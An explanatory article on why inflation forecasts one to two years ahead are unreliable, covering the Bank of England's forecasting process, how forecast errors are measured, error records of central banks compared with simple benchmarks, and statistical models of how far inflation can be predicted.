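# Why inflation forecasts one to two years ahead are unreliable

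## How an inflation forecast is made and how its errors are measured

An inflation forecast is an estimate of how fast consumer prices will be rising at a future date. Finance ministries, commercial banks and research institutes publish them too, but central banks depend on them most, because a change in interest rates takes a long time to affect prices. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) collects studies of that delay. The largest effect on inflation comes about nine months after the rate change in some studies and as much as four years after in others. A central bank that wants inflation at 2% in 2028 therefore has to act well before then, based on a forecast of where inflation is heading.

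Inflation forecasts are usually close for the current quarter, but one to two years ahead they do little better than simple rules of thumb. Energy shocks have invalidated these longer-range forecasts twice in five years, during the inflation surge of 2021-23 and after the US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026.

### The number being forecast

Forecasters usually try to predict the consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services weighted by what households spend on each. In Britain the Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles it. The ONS (2026) put the index at 144.9 for October 2026 (2015 = 100), up from 139.8 a year earlier, so the annual rate was 144.9 / 139.8 − 1, or 3.6%. This is headline inflation, which covers the whole basket. Core inflation, which leaves out energy and food (and, in Britain, alcohol and tobacco), was 2.8% that month.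 Motor fuel prices rose by a third over the year, which explains much of the gap between the two rates.

A forecast's horizon is the time between the date it is made and the date it is about. The way the annual rate is calculated makes short horizons easier to forecast than they look. Suppose a basket costs £100 every month until one March, when its price rises permanently to £103. The annual rate is zero in February, rises to 3% in March and stays there through the following February. The next month it returns to zero, even though nothing has become cheaper, because the basket also cost £103 a year earlier. Economists call this a base effect, and anyone who saw the price rise can predict the later fall in the rate.

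A forecaster using the actual index figures up to October 2026 to predict annual inflation for April 2027 has to guess only half of the year's price changes, because the other half has already happened. The index was 142.1 in April 2026, and prices had risen 2.0% by October. If prices then stayed flat for six months, annual inflation in April 2027 would be 2.0%. If they rose by 1.6%, as they did between October 2025 and April 2026, it would be 3.6%. In a forecast twelve months ahead, the forecaster has to guess all twelve monthly changes. In a forecast twenty-four months ahead, the forecaster also has to guess the price level in the comparison month.

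Tax changes produce base effects that forecasters can predict years ahead. The British Budget of October 2026 extended a freeze on fuel duty and a tax cut on electricity bills, both until July 2027. The Bank of England expects these measures to lower annual inflation by a quarter of a percentage point in the second quarter of 2027 and to raise it by the same amount a year later, when prices without the tax relief will be compared with prices that included it.

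### How the Bank of England builds a forecast

The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets Bank Rate, the policy interest rate, and aims for 2% CPI inflation. Four times a year, the Bank's staff prepare a forecast for the next three years. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes the steps.

The staff start with the near term. For the first two quarters (three for CPI inflation, because price data come out sooner), they use statistical models that extrapolate recent movements and take in new data as they arrive. The inflation models work on detailed components of the basket, each with its own trend and seasonal pattern. Economic theory plays little part. In November 2026 the near-term path ran month by month to March 2027, and some of its inputs were almost known already. The staff had weekly petrol and diesel prices for the first half of October.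 They also had a fair idea of the regulator Ofgem's next cap on household energy bills, which they expected to rise from £1,723 to about £2,150 in January.

Beyond that, the forecast comes from a structural model, which takes the near-term figures as its fixed starting point. A structural model is a set of equations meant to describe how households, firms and the central bank behave and affect one another. The Bank's is COMPASS, a "dynamic stochastic general equilibrium" model, in which firms and many households plan ahead, the other households follow a rule of thumb, and random shocks repeatedly push the economy off course. Its equations link spending to output, output to wages and prices (the Phillips curve), and interest rates to all of them. Smaller models supply what COMPASS leaves out, such as the unemployment rate, which a separate model derives from COMPASS's results.

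Some inputs come from outside the models altogether. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, list what the staff take as given:

- Bank Rate follows the path that traders have priced into interest-rate swaps.
- Oil and gas prices follow the futures markets, where traders agree prices today for delivery later.
- Sterling follows a path halfway between staying where it is and moving as interest-rate differences imply.
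- Taxes and public spending follow announced government plans.

Each of these is a conditioning path. The conventions behind these paths sometimes change. Before August 2004, for example, the Bank's main projections assumed that Bank Rate would stay constant.

In practice, judgement also enters at every stage. The staff adjust the near-term numbers for news not yet reflected in the models, and the MPC can ask for changes to later parts of the forecast. In 2023 and 2024 the committee assumed that wage and price growth would be more persistent than the models implied, and Abiry and colleagues find that this reduced the errors. The result is the central projection, the single path that the Bank publishes as its main forecast. It used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement", but now a majority of members need only agree that it is a reasonable baseline. In April 2026, two months into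 the war, the Bank temporarily replaced the single path with three scenarios (Reuters, 2026).

### Why the forecast need not be what the Bank expects

A forecast made this way holds only if the conditioning paths do. Formally, the Bank publishes the most likely outcome rather than the average one, but that outcome is the most likely only if the paths hold, and the MPC may not expect them to.

The interest-rate path assumed in a forecast can differ widely from what market participants expect. In November 2026 the market path had Bank Rate rising to about 4.9% at the end of 2027 and still near 4.7% in late 2029. In a Bank of England survey of market participants, the median answer for two and three years ahead was 3.5%. Market prices include compensation for risk as well as expectations, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Still, the central projection assumed tighter policy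 than those participants expected and so, other things equal, showed lower inflation than the same model would have produced with their interest-rate path.

*Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) shows that the interest-rate paths implied by market prices have long been poor predictors of Bank Rate. In 2010-11 markets priced in rate rises that didn't happen, and during the tightening after the pandemic they repeatedly expected looser policy than the Bank delivered. The obvious fix is for the MPC to publish the path it expects, but the standard objection is that people would read it as a promise. As a compromise, Coroneo proposes letting the staff's model generate the path, so that the forecast doesn't rely on market assumptions and no MPC member is bound by it.

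Assumed paths for energy prices also become outdated quickly. The November forecast used market prices averaged over the fifteen working days to 27 October, when the nearest Brent crude oil contract averaged $108 a barrel. On 5 November, the day the Bank published the forecast, the price shown on the Financial News web page for *Energy bills push Bank of England to 8-1 rate rise* (2026) was $97.25.

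The paths can also be inconsistent with each other. If everyone expects the government to spend more than it has announced, traders price in a higher Bank Rate. The staff include that higher rate in the forecast but not the spending that caused it, so the growth projection is too low.

The Bank of England says that its forecasts, being conditional, are not designed to maximise accuracy. This matters when interpreting their errors, but the errors are still worth measuring because households, firms and newspapers read the published number as a prediction.

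### Measuring the errors

A forecast error is the actual figure minus the forecast, so a positive error means that inflation was higher than predicted. Statisticians do not revise the headline CPI after publication, although their estimates of its seasonal pattern shift a little. GDP figures are revised, which changes the measured errors. Since August 2021 the Bank's typical error for GDP growth in the current quarter has been 0.5 percentage points against the first published figures and 1.4 against the revised ones. For CPI inflation it has been 0.3 on either basis.

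Two statistics summarise a set of *N* errors *e*. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the size of a typical miss, and the bias is the average error with its sign kept:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2} \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

Here are four invented forecasts, in per cent:

| Forecast | Outturn | Error | Error squared |
|---|---|---|---|
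| 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | +3.0 | 9.00 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 1.00 |

The errors add up to 4.0, so the bias is +1.0 percentage point, meaning that inflation came in one point above forecast on average. The squared errors add up to 10.5. Their mean is 2.625, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is about 1.6 points. Averaging the misses without their signs would give 1.25. The RMSE is larger because squaring gives big misses extra weight, and the third forecast accounts for 9.0 of the 10.5. Without it, the RMSE drops to 0.7 and the bias to 0.3. Likewise, with real data, results for any period that includes 2022 depend heavily on that year.

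Bias is also hard to interpret, because a forecaster with a sound method will look biased after two large upward shocks and no downward ones. Statisticians test whether the average error is further from zero than chance would explain, but the test cannot distinguish a faulty method from a run of bad luck in one direction.

Efficiency is about information: a forecast is efficient if nothing known at the time could have improved it. The easier tests use only the forecaster's own record. One fits a straight line through past pairs of forecasts and outturns,

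$$\text{outturn} = a + b \times \text{forecast},$$

and checks whether *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *b* were 0.5, say, the forecaster should have halved every predicted movement. Another test looks at revisions. If upward revisions tend to come before positive errors, the forecaster has been reacting too little to news. Harder tests bring in other variables. Suppose inflation regularly beats the forecast after the same forecaster has predicted strong wage growth. The assumed link from wages to prices is then probably too weak, though with only two variables in the test a third one could be behind the pattern.

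An RMSE of 1.6 is hard to judge on its own, because how good it is depends on how turbulent the period was. Evaluators therefore compare it with the RMSE of a benchmark forecast, a simple rule that a serious forecast should beat. The simplest benchmark is the random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay at its latest value. A slightly more sophisticated one is an autoregressive model, which predicts inflation from its last one or two values and usually forecasts a gradual return to its average. Evaluators divide the benchmark's RMSE by the forecaster's, so a ratio above 1 means the forecaster was more accurate. If the random walk had missed the four invented outturns by an RMSE of 2.1 points, the ratio would be 2.1 / 1.6, or about 1.3. The same shocks affect both forecasts, so the ratio largely removes the effect of the period's turbulence.

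Rules this simple are surprisingly hard to beat. Coroneo attributes this to their robustness: they have almost nothing to estimate, so they cannot be fitted to noise in past data, and they depend on few relationships that could break down.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from wrong conditioning paths, which are the future values a forecast assumes for variables such as interest rates. In August 2021 market prices implied that Bank Rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the MPC raised it by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. Assuming too small a rise should, on its own, have made the inflation forecast too high, so it partly offset much larger errors in the other direction.

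Errors caused by wrong assumptions about the paths of inputs such as gas prices are the easiest to isolate. Abiry and colleagues describe rerunning the model behind an old forecast with the actual paths in place of the assumed ones. The method attributes the part of the error that disappears to the assumptions. The result depends on the model's accuracy. If its equations understate the effect of gas prices on inflation, the method will attribute too little of the error to the assumed gas price path.

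New shocks are a second source of error, and they overlap with the first, since an unforeseen war also makes the assumed path for oil prices wrong. In early February 2026, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast that inflation would fall back to around 2% from April. War broke out at the end of that month, and inflation in April was 2.8%. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report April 2026* (2026) attributed the overshoot mainly to higher fuel prices and partly to services prices. Other shocks, such as the supply-chain bottlenecks that followed the pandemic, have no conditioning path.

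Economists distinguish demand shocks, which move prices and output in the same direction, from supply shocks, which move them in opposite directions. A burst of government spending is a demand shock. An energy shortage is a supply shock, because it raises prices and lowers output. The difference matters to forecasters because the central bank's response is harder to predict after a supply shock. Higher interest rates lower both inflation and output, and in a boom the central bank wants both. After an energy shock, higher rates still lower inflation but deepen the slump, so policymakers have to choose how much lost output to accept.

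Even a forecaster who knew every future oil price could use a model that misjudges how strongly and how quickly one variable affects another. The Bank's core models are linear, so a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Firms do not seem to respond in proportion like this. In a Bank survey, the share of firms changing their prices every month rose from 22% in 2019 to 36% in 2022, and firms that change prices more often pass on changes in their costs faster. An equation fitted to the calm years before would have missed this change.

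Judgement, the last of the four, is the hardest to audit. A manual adjustment can correct for a bad equation, as the MPC's did in 2023 and 2024, but it can also let forecasters keep using that equation. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, warned of this in his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, and Coroneo agrees with him that the remedy is to record each adjustment and the reason for it. The Bank's staff say they intend to do this more systematically. Until they have such a record, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of a given error came from the models and how much from the adjustments.

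## How accurate forecasts six to twenty-four months ahead have been

The Bank of England's inflation forecasts are very accurate for the quarter in progress, but its two-year forecasts for 2022-25 typically missed by about five percentage points. Both results come from the Bank's evaluation of its forecasts since 2015, which also gives the errors for the calmer years before the pandemic. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and a positive bias means that inflation was higher than forecast.

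| Period | Measure | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015-25 | RMSE | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2015-25 | Bias | 0.0 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
| 2015-19 | RMSE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2015-19 | Bias | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2022-25 | RMSE | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 2022-25 | Bias | 0.0 | +1.9 | +3.9 | +3.8 |

Before the pandemic, forecasts three years ahead were about as accurate as forecasts one year ahead, and overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. In 2022-25, the typical miss in forecasts beyond the current quarter was six to ten times larger, and most misses were in the same direction. Figures for the whole decade combine the two periods, so they don't accurately describe either one.

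The notes to the Bank's figures say the forecasts are grouped by the date the Bank made them, but the numbers make sense only if they are grouped by the quarter being forecast. A three-year forecast made in November 2019 covered the end of 2022, when inflation averaged 10.8%. That miss alone would have raised the three-year RMSE for 2015-19 to about 2, but the published figure is 0.5.

On this reading, 2022-25 covers fifteen quarters, but they provide far fewer than fifteen independent tests, because the annual rates for neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarterly price changes and a single surge produced nearly all the large misses. There is even less evidence on forecasts made since the surge began. When the Bank did its evaluation, only seven of the two-year forecasts and three of the three-year forecasts it had made since the start of 2022 had reached their target dates.

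The figures for 2015-19 probably understate the Bank's usual error. The evaluation begins with forecasts made in February 2015, so its two-year errors start in 2017 and leave out 2015, when inflation fell almost to zero. Charles Goodhart, a founding member of the Monetary Policy Committee, and the economist Manoj Pradhan found in *A Snapshot of Central Bank (Two Year) Forecasting* (2023) that the Bank's two-year forecasts for 2015 were between 1.6 and 1.9 points too high. In Coroneo's data, which cover 2014 to 2018, the average two-year error, ignoring its sign, was 0.9 points. A typical two-year error in quiet times is therefore probably closer to one point than to half a point.

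### How quickly accuracy falls

The Bank's evaluation jumps from the current quarter to one year ahead, so it has no figure for six months. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a more detailed record. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, calculated the RMSE of the ECB's forecasts for every quarter up to two years ahead, using euro area inflation from spring 2012 to early 2024:

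| Quarters ahead | Headline inflation | Core inflation | Energy inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 7.96 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.89 | 10.66 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.18 | 12.58 |
| 5 | 2.55 | 1.29 | 12.72 |
| 6 | 2.62 | 1.38 | 12.51 |
| 7 | 2.66 | 1.45 | 12.35 |
| 8 | 2.66 | 1.49 | 12.23 |

Accuracy falls fastest in the first year. The error in headline inflation forecasts grows by about half a percentage point or more in each of the first four quarters, then by a total of a quarter of a point over the next four. The error is half its two-year size at six months and 90% of it at one year.

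Much of this pattern arises because the annual rate covers four quarterly price changes. Forecasters have to predict two of them when looking six months ahead, and all four when looking a year or more ahead.

When inflation starts to depart from the forecast, it probably tends to keep going in the same direction. The error with two quarters to forecast is 1.31 / 2.40, or 55%, of the error with four. If the surprises in each quarter were equally large and unrelated to each other, some would cancel out, and the share would be √(2/4), or 71%. If every surprise in a given forecast had the same size and direction, it would be 2/4, or 50%. The low share could also come partly from the later quarters being harder to forecast.

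Forecast errors for core inflation, which excludes energy and food, are smaller, but they are still growing in the second year, when energy errors have stopped growing. Core inflation moves less, and once Chahad and colleagues adjust for this, the ECB's core forecasts are about as accurate as its headline forecasts.

For Britain, the six-month figures come from Coroneo, who compared the Bank's errors with those of two simple benchmarks, the random walk (or no-change rule) and an autoregression. The table gives mean absolute errors, meaning the average miss with the sign dropped, in percentage points:

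| Period | Forecast | Current quarter | Six months ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014-18 | Bank of England | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2014-18 | Autoregression | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 2014-18 | No change | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.32 | 2.03 |
| 2019-23 | Bank of England | 0.21 | 1.13 | 2.39 | 3.06 |
| 2019-23 | Autoregression | 0.62 | 1.79 | 2.80 | 3.04 |
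| 2019-23 | No change | 0.97 | 2.31 | 3.09 | 3.57 |

In the quiet years, the Bank's six-month forecasts were off by half a point on average. In 2019-23 they were off by more than a point on average, but a few very bad quarters raised the average. Half of the errors in that period were smaller than 0.6 points, and the largest was 4.4.

### The comparison with simple rules

Six months ahead, the autoregression's average error was about 60% larger than the Bank's in both 2014-18 and 2019-23. One year ahead, it was 25% larger in the first period and 17% larger in the second. Two years ahead, the Bank was much more accurate than the autoregression in 2014-18 and about as accurate in 2019-23.

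The Bank of England's own comparison covers 2015-25 and tests its forecasts against three benchmarks that are harder to beat. The first is a Bayesian vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts twenty economic variables together from their past values, with built-in assumptions that stop it from fitting noise. The second is the Bank's structural model, COMPASS, run without staff judgement. The third is the average of a survey of outside forecasters. The table gives the RMSE ratios, where a ratio above 1 means the Bank's forecasts were more accurate.

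| Competitor | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| COMPASS alone | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Outside forecasters | no data | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's lead over the models is clear in the current quarter, small at one year and gone at two. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, however, the Bank gave COMPASS and the vector autoregression its staff's near-term forecasts as a starting point, so both gained some of the staff's advantage at short horizons. The test also used the version of COMPASS that the Bank adopted in February 2025, with a treatment of energy that the staff had improved after the surge, so the Bank could not have used it in 2021. The simple autoregression had neither advantage, but it still matched the Bank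 at two years.

Coroneo reaches a more favourable conclusion, that the Bank's forecasts "significantly outperformed common time series benchmarks". She used a test devised by the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It assigns each forecast a loss based on its error, takes the difference between two forecasters' losses in each quarter, and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. The result depends on how the loss grows with the size of the error. Coroneo tried four versions: squared errors, absolute errors, and two formulas that penalise errors in one direction more heavily.

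Measured by absolute errors, the Bank's forecasts were more accurate than the no-change rule at every horizon in 2019-23, and more accurate than the autoregression up to a year ahead. Their advantage was statistically significant under all four versions of the comparison only in 2014-18, and only for the current quarter and two years ahead. With squared errors, a few quarters in 2022 dominate the calculation and make any difference hard to establish. The right version depends on what the forecast is for. A central bank that fears one eight-point miss more than eight one-point misses should prefer squared errors, and by that measure the case for the Bank's longer forecasts is weaker than Coroneo's summary suggests. Each half of her sample also has only twenty quarters.

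The no-change rule, which predicts that inflation in two years will be the same as it is now, did especially badly in Britain in 2014-18. Inflation fell almost to zero and then climbed back to about 3%, and the rule missed both movements. The Bank's longer forecasts stayed close to the 2% target and were more accurate over this period.

The no-change rule, which assumes that prices will rise as much over the next year as they did over the last, has a stronger reputation in the United States, largely because of a 2001 paper by Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian. They found that models predicting inflation from unemployment did no better than the rule over the fifteen years from the mid-1980s. Inflation was unusually stable in that period, which suits the rule. The British figures show how much worse it can do when inflation swings.

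Forecasts that include human judgement are harder to beat. In a 2013 handbook chapter, Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared a large set of models with surveys of professional forecasters, and the surveys were usually more accurate. One very simple method came close to the surveys' accuracy. It starts from a good estimate of current inflation and draws a smooth path to the rate that forecasters expect in the long run. This suggests that most of the skill in an inflation forecast lies in knowing where inflation is now and where it will settle, and that forecasters add little about the path in between.

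A central bank's larger staff does not guarantee more accurate forecasts either. Chudik and Martínez García, in *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, compared 318 forecasts by the staff of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) with the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters. The forecasts were for consumer price inflation over the following four quarters, and ran from 1980 to 2019. The RMSE was 1.28 points for the Fed's staff and 1.26 for Blue Chip, and averaging the two forecasts lowered it to 1.24. The staff did better early in the period, and Blue Chip generally did better from the early 2000s. Even before the pandemic, one staff forecast in ten was more than 2.6 points too high or more than 2.1 points too low.

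### Two-year forecasts and the inflation target

Central banks' two-year inflation forecasts barely move. Goodhart and Pradhan collected those of the Bank of England, the ECB and the Fed from the start of inflation targeting at each bank. The Bank of England's forecasts averaged 2.01% in 1997-2008 and 2.00% in 2011-19, after the older ones were adjusted to fit today's 2% target. Central banks set interest rates to bring inflation back to target in about two years, so a bank that published a two-year forecast far from its target would be admitting that its interest rate was wrong.

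Monetary policy makes the accuracy of two-year forecasts hard to judge. Suppose a central bank always steered inflation back to 2%, and new shocks then pushed it away from 2% at random. The bank's forecast would be 2% every time, and the correlation between forecasts and outturns would be zero, even though neither the policy nor the forecasting had gone wrong. Goodhart and Pradhan therefore ignore the correlation and apply three other tests. They look for misses of more than two percentage points, and for misses of more than one point that do not begin to shrink within two or three quarters. They also calculate the factor by which the forecasts would have to be multiplied to fit the outturns best, which should be close to 1.

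Large misses were rare outside crises. In calmer periods, the average two-year miss at the three banks was between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, except at the Fed in 2003-08, where it was 1.4. During the financial crisis, the Bank of England cut its two-year forecasts to between 0.5% and 1.6%, and these were too low by more than two points on average. The three banks' two-year forecasts from the first three quarters of 2020 were 3.5 to 7.8 points too low.

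Long one-sided runs were much more common. Between 1999 and 2008 the ECB's two-year forecasts averaged 1.7%, and inflation ran slightly above 2%. Between 2011 and 2019 the forecasts averaged 1.6%, and inflation was just under 1%. The best-fitting factor was 1.30 in the first period and 0.79 in the second. Over the two decades together it was 1.08 because the errors nearly cancelled, so a bias test on the whole sample would miss both runs. *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting* (2025), the journal version, keeps this argument and blames the errors on too much faith in the public's belief that inflation will return to target, and on a failure to notice the forces holding inflation down in the 2010s. The evidence for the first explanation is indirect, because the banks' internal calculations were not available to test whether forecasts that gave less weight to expectations would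 have done better.

American policymakers' forecasts also stayed close to target as inflation rose. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) examines the projections of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In December 2020 the median projection for core inflation was 1.8% for 2021 and 1.9% for 2022. Actual core inflation was 4.5% and 4.7%. Core inflation leaves out energy and food, so the rise in households' own fuel and food bills cannot explain these misses.

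The study compares inflation forecasts by policymakers, professional forecasters and households, and the table gives their mean absolute errors in percentage points. The policymakers' figures are for core inflation, while the others are for one-year-ahead forecasts of headline consumer price inflation, which is more volatile. The earlier forecasts date from 2011-19 for policymakers and 2013-19 for the other groups.

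| Forecaster | Before the pandemic | April 2020 to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fed policymakers, current year | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Fed policymakers, next year | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| Fed policymakers, year after next | 0.38 | 1.31 |
| Professional forecasters (Blue Chip) | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Households (University of Michigan survey) | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Households (New York Fed survey) | 1.83 | 2.55 |

The policymakers' projections are for the final quarter of each calendar year, so those for "next year" are made between twelve and twenty-one months ahead. Private forecasters who predicted the same core measure had errors close to the policymakers' in both periods. The study's summary gives the increase in errors as about threefold for all three groups, but in its detailed figures the policymakers' errors for the next year rose fivefold and the households' errors less than doubled.

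Households in the Michigan survey were slightly more accurate than the professionals after the pandemic began. To correct for households' habit of always expecting high inflation, the study subtracts each group's average pre-pandemic error from its later forecasts. The Michigan households are still more accurate, with an average miss of 2.5 points against 3.0 for the professionals. But this is one episode, and households had been much less accurate before it, so nobody in 2020 had good reason to prefer their forecasts. The New York Fed's households seem to have roughly applied the no-change rule, since their expectations followed actual inflation with a lag of a year.

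Errors shrank again as inflation fell. In *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues (2024) found that the ECB's short-term errors were close to their pre-pandemic size by early 2024. In *Learning from misses*, Bobasu and Pierluigi (2026) report noticeably smaller errors one year ahead, using data up to the third quarter of 2025.

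The Czech National Bank's record is similar. Its forecasts missed badly in 2020-22, but Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková (2026), in *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*, report that its 2024 forecasts, checked over their first six quarters, had smaller errors than even those of the stable years 2016-18. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates, because food prices rose faster than expected after poor harvests. The bank had improved its models in the meantime, but it also faced smaller shocks, and two good years are too few to separate the two explanations. In Britain, one-year forecasts became more accurate from late 2022, but inflation kept exceeding the two- and three-year forecasts.

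### What "no worse than others" means

Central banks often defend their record by saying that other forecasters did no better. The comparisons above support this defence for the Bank of England, whose errors are not clearly larger than those of outside forecasters. They would be if the Bank had made a blunder that others avoided. The statistical models also predicted too little inflation after 2020, which suggests that the Bank's bias in those years came at least partly from a run of upward shocks.

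However, the forecasters in these comparisons are not independent. They read the same data, take their assumptions about interest rates and oil from the same markets, and learned similar economics. The Chicago Fed cites shared frameworks as one reason policymakers' and professionals' projections moved so closely together. If those frameworks led forecasters to underestimate how long inflation would last, everyone who used them would have missed by a similar amount, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the mistake.

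The Bank of England's inflation forecasts had room for improvement even though they were about as accurate as other forecasters'. In the Bank's tests, a simple correction (adding a constant or multiplying by a fixed factor) would have made its three-year forecasts significantly more accurate over 2015-25. This is weak evidence of a fault in the method, because the right correction is much easier to find afterwards than it was in 2020.

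Matching the autoregression is less reassuring than matching other experts, because the autoregression uses only past inflation, while the Bank's forecast draws on a large staff, several models and nine policymakers. In that decade, the Bank's two-year forecasts were not measurably more accurate than the autoregression's. The Bank's forecast is still useful because, unlike the autoregression, it can show what would happen to inflation if interest rates or gas prices took a different path, and it gives the committee a consistent account of the economy to argue about.

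A ratio also doesn't show how large the errors are. For an employer negotiating a two-year pay deal in 2021, a forecast that would miss by several percentage points was no more useful because other forecasts would too. Absolute errors matter for decisions like this, and their size depends mostly on whether a large shock occurs before the target date. The Bank's typical error one year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015-19 and 3.7 in 2022-25, and forecasters cannot know in advance which kind of period will come next.

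## Why little of inflation is predictable beyond a year

Even a forecaster with a perfect model of the economy could not forecast inflation accurately two years ahead, because most of the shocks that will move it have not happened yet. The longer the effects of past shocks last, the more this forecaster could predict. The simplest model for quantifying this is a first-order autoregression, in which inflation gradually returns to target after each shock.

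### Inflation that returns to target

Let *x* be the gap between inflation and the target. Each quarter a fraction *p* of the previous gap remains, where *p* is between 0 and 1, and a new shock *e* arrives:

$$x_t = p\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

The shocks average zero, have a standard deviation of *s* and are unrelated to each other. The best forecast *h* quarters ahead is therefore the part of today's gap that will remain, *p*<sup>*h*</sup>*x*<sub>*t*</sub>. The forecast error consists of the shocks that arrive in the meantime:

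$$e_{t+h} + p\,e_{t+h-1} + \dots + p^{h-1}e_{t+1}$$

The latest shock counts in full, while the earlier ones have partly faded. Because the shocks are unrelated, their variances add up:

$$s^2\left(1 + p^2 + \dots + p^{2(h-1)}\right) = s^2\,\frac{1-p^{2h}}{1-p^2}$$

At long horizons *p*<sup>2*h*</sup> shrinks towards zero, and the error variance rises to *s*²/(1 − *p*²). This is the variance of inflation around its target, so it is also the error variance of someone who ignores the data and always predicts the target. The predictable share is the fraction of this variance that the best forecast removes:

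$$1 - \frac{s^2(1-p^{2h})/(1-p^2)}{s^2/(1-p^2)} = p^{2h}$$

Here are the results for *p* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.4 percentage points. The values are illustrative, not estimates for any country.

| Quarters ahead | Part of today's gap expected to remain | Typical error (points) | Predictable share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 0.51 | 41% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.61 | 17% |
| 8 | 17% | 0.66 | 3% |

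Always predicting the target would give a typical error of 0.67 points, so the perfect model is hardly any better two years ahead. The model's error stops growing after about a year, as does the error in the European Central Bank's forecasts.

The predictable share is sensitive to *p*. If 90% of the gap remained each quarter, the share would be 43% at one year and 19% at two. If half remained, the share would be below 1% at one year.

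These shares are averages over all starting points, and more of inflation is predictable when it starts far from target. If inflation is 4% and the target is 2%, the model forecasts 2.8% in one year and 2.3% in two. Its typical error is 0.61 percentage points at one year, against 1.02 for someone who predicts 2%, and 0.66 against 0.74 at two years. A forecaster can therefore say something useful about the first year after a large shock, but much less about the second.

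In the same model, the no-change rule can do so badly at two years because its error includes today's temporary gap as well as the future one. In the example, its typical error at two years is 0.86 points, which is larger than the error from always predicting the target.

Real forecasts also appear to contain little information beyond similar horizons. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) tested the average forecasts that the survey firm Consensus Economics collects for the G7 countries and the euro area. One test checked whether the mean squared error was clearly below the variance of the variable, and the other whether forecasts and outturns were positively correlated. They started one quarter ahead and lengthened the horizon until a test no longer detected any information. They concluded that forecasts of key macroeconomic variables are "barely informative" beyond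 two to four quarters. The tests can miss a weak signal in a short sample, so longer forecasts may still contain some information.

The limit also depends on how economists define the variable. Breitung and Knüppel cite Galbraith and Tkacz, who found that forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, while forecasts of annual growth were informative for about four. Annual rates overlap from one quarter to the next, which makes them look more predictable.

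Large errors alone therefore do not show that a forecaster did poorly. Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, give the extreme case of a series that is pure noise around zero. The best forecast is always zero, even though the actual values keep moving.

### A trend that moves

The autoregression assumes that inflation always returns to the same level. Over several decades it often hasn't. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, therefore split inflation π into a wandering trend τ and temporary noise η:

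$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t \qquad\qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A noise shock η lasts one quarter, but a trend shock ε changes inflation permanently. Neither is predictable, so the best forecast for every future quarter is the current trend. Forecasters cannot observe the trend directly and have to estimate it from past inflation. Their error variance *h* quarters ahead is

$$F + h\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2,$$

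where *F* is the error variance of the trend estimate, σ<sub>ε</sub> is the standard deviation of the trend shocks and σ<sub>η</sub> that of the noise. Only the noise in the target quarter matters, but the trend shocks accumulate. Unlike in the autoregression, the error has no ceiling.

Stock and Watson estimated the model on the US GDP price index, which covers everything the economy produces. The first two rows below are their estimates, and the others follow from the formula. All figures are in percentage points at an annual rate, and the errors are for inflation in a single quarter.

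| | 1960-83 | 1984-2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend shocks (standard deviation) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Typical error one quarter ahead | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Typical error four quarters ahead | 2.02 | 0.88 |
| Typical error eight quarters ahead | 2.73 | 1.02 |

The noise was almost the same in both periods, but the trend shocks shrank by more than two-thirds. So as the horizon lengthened from one quarter to eight, the forecast error roughly doubled in the earlier period but grew by only about a third in the later one.

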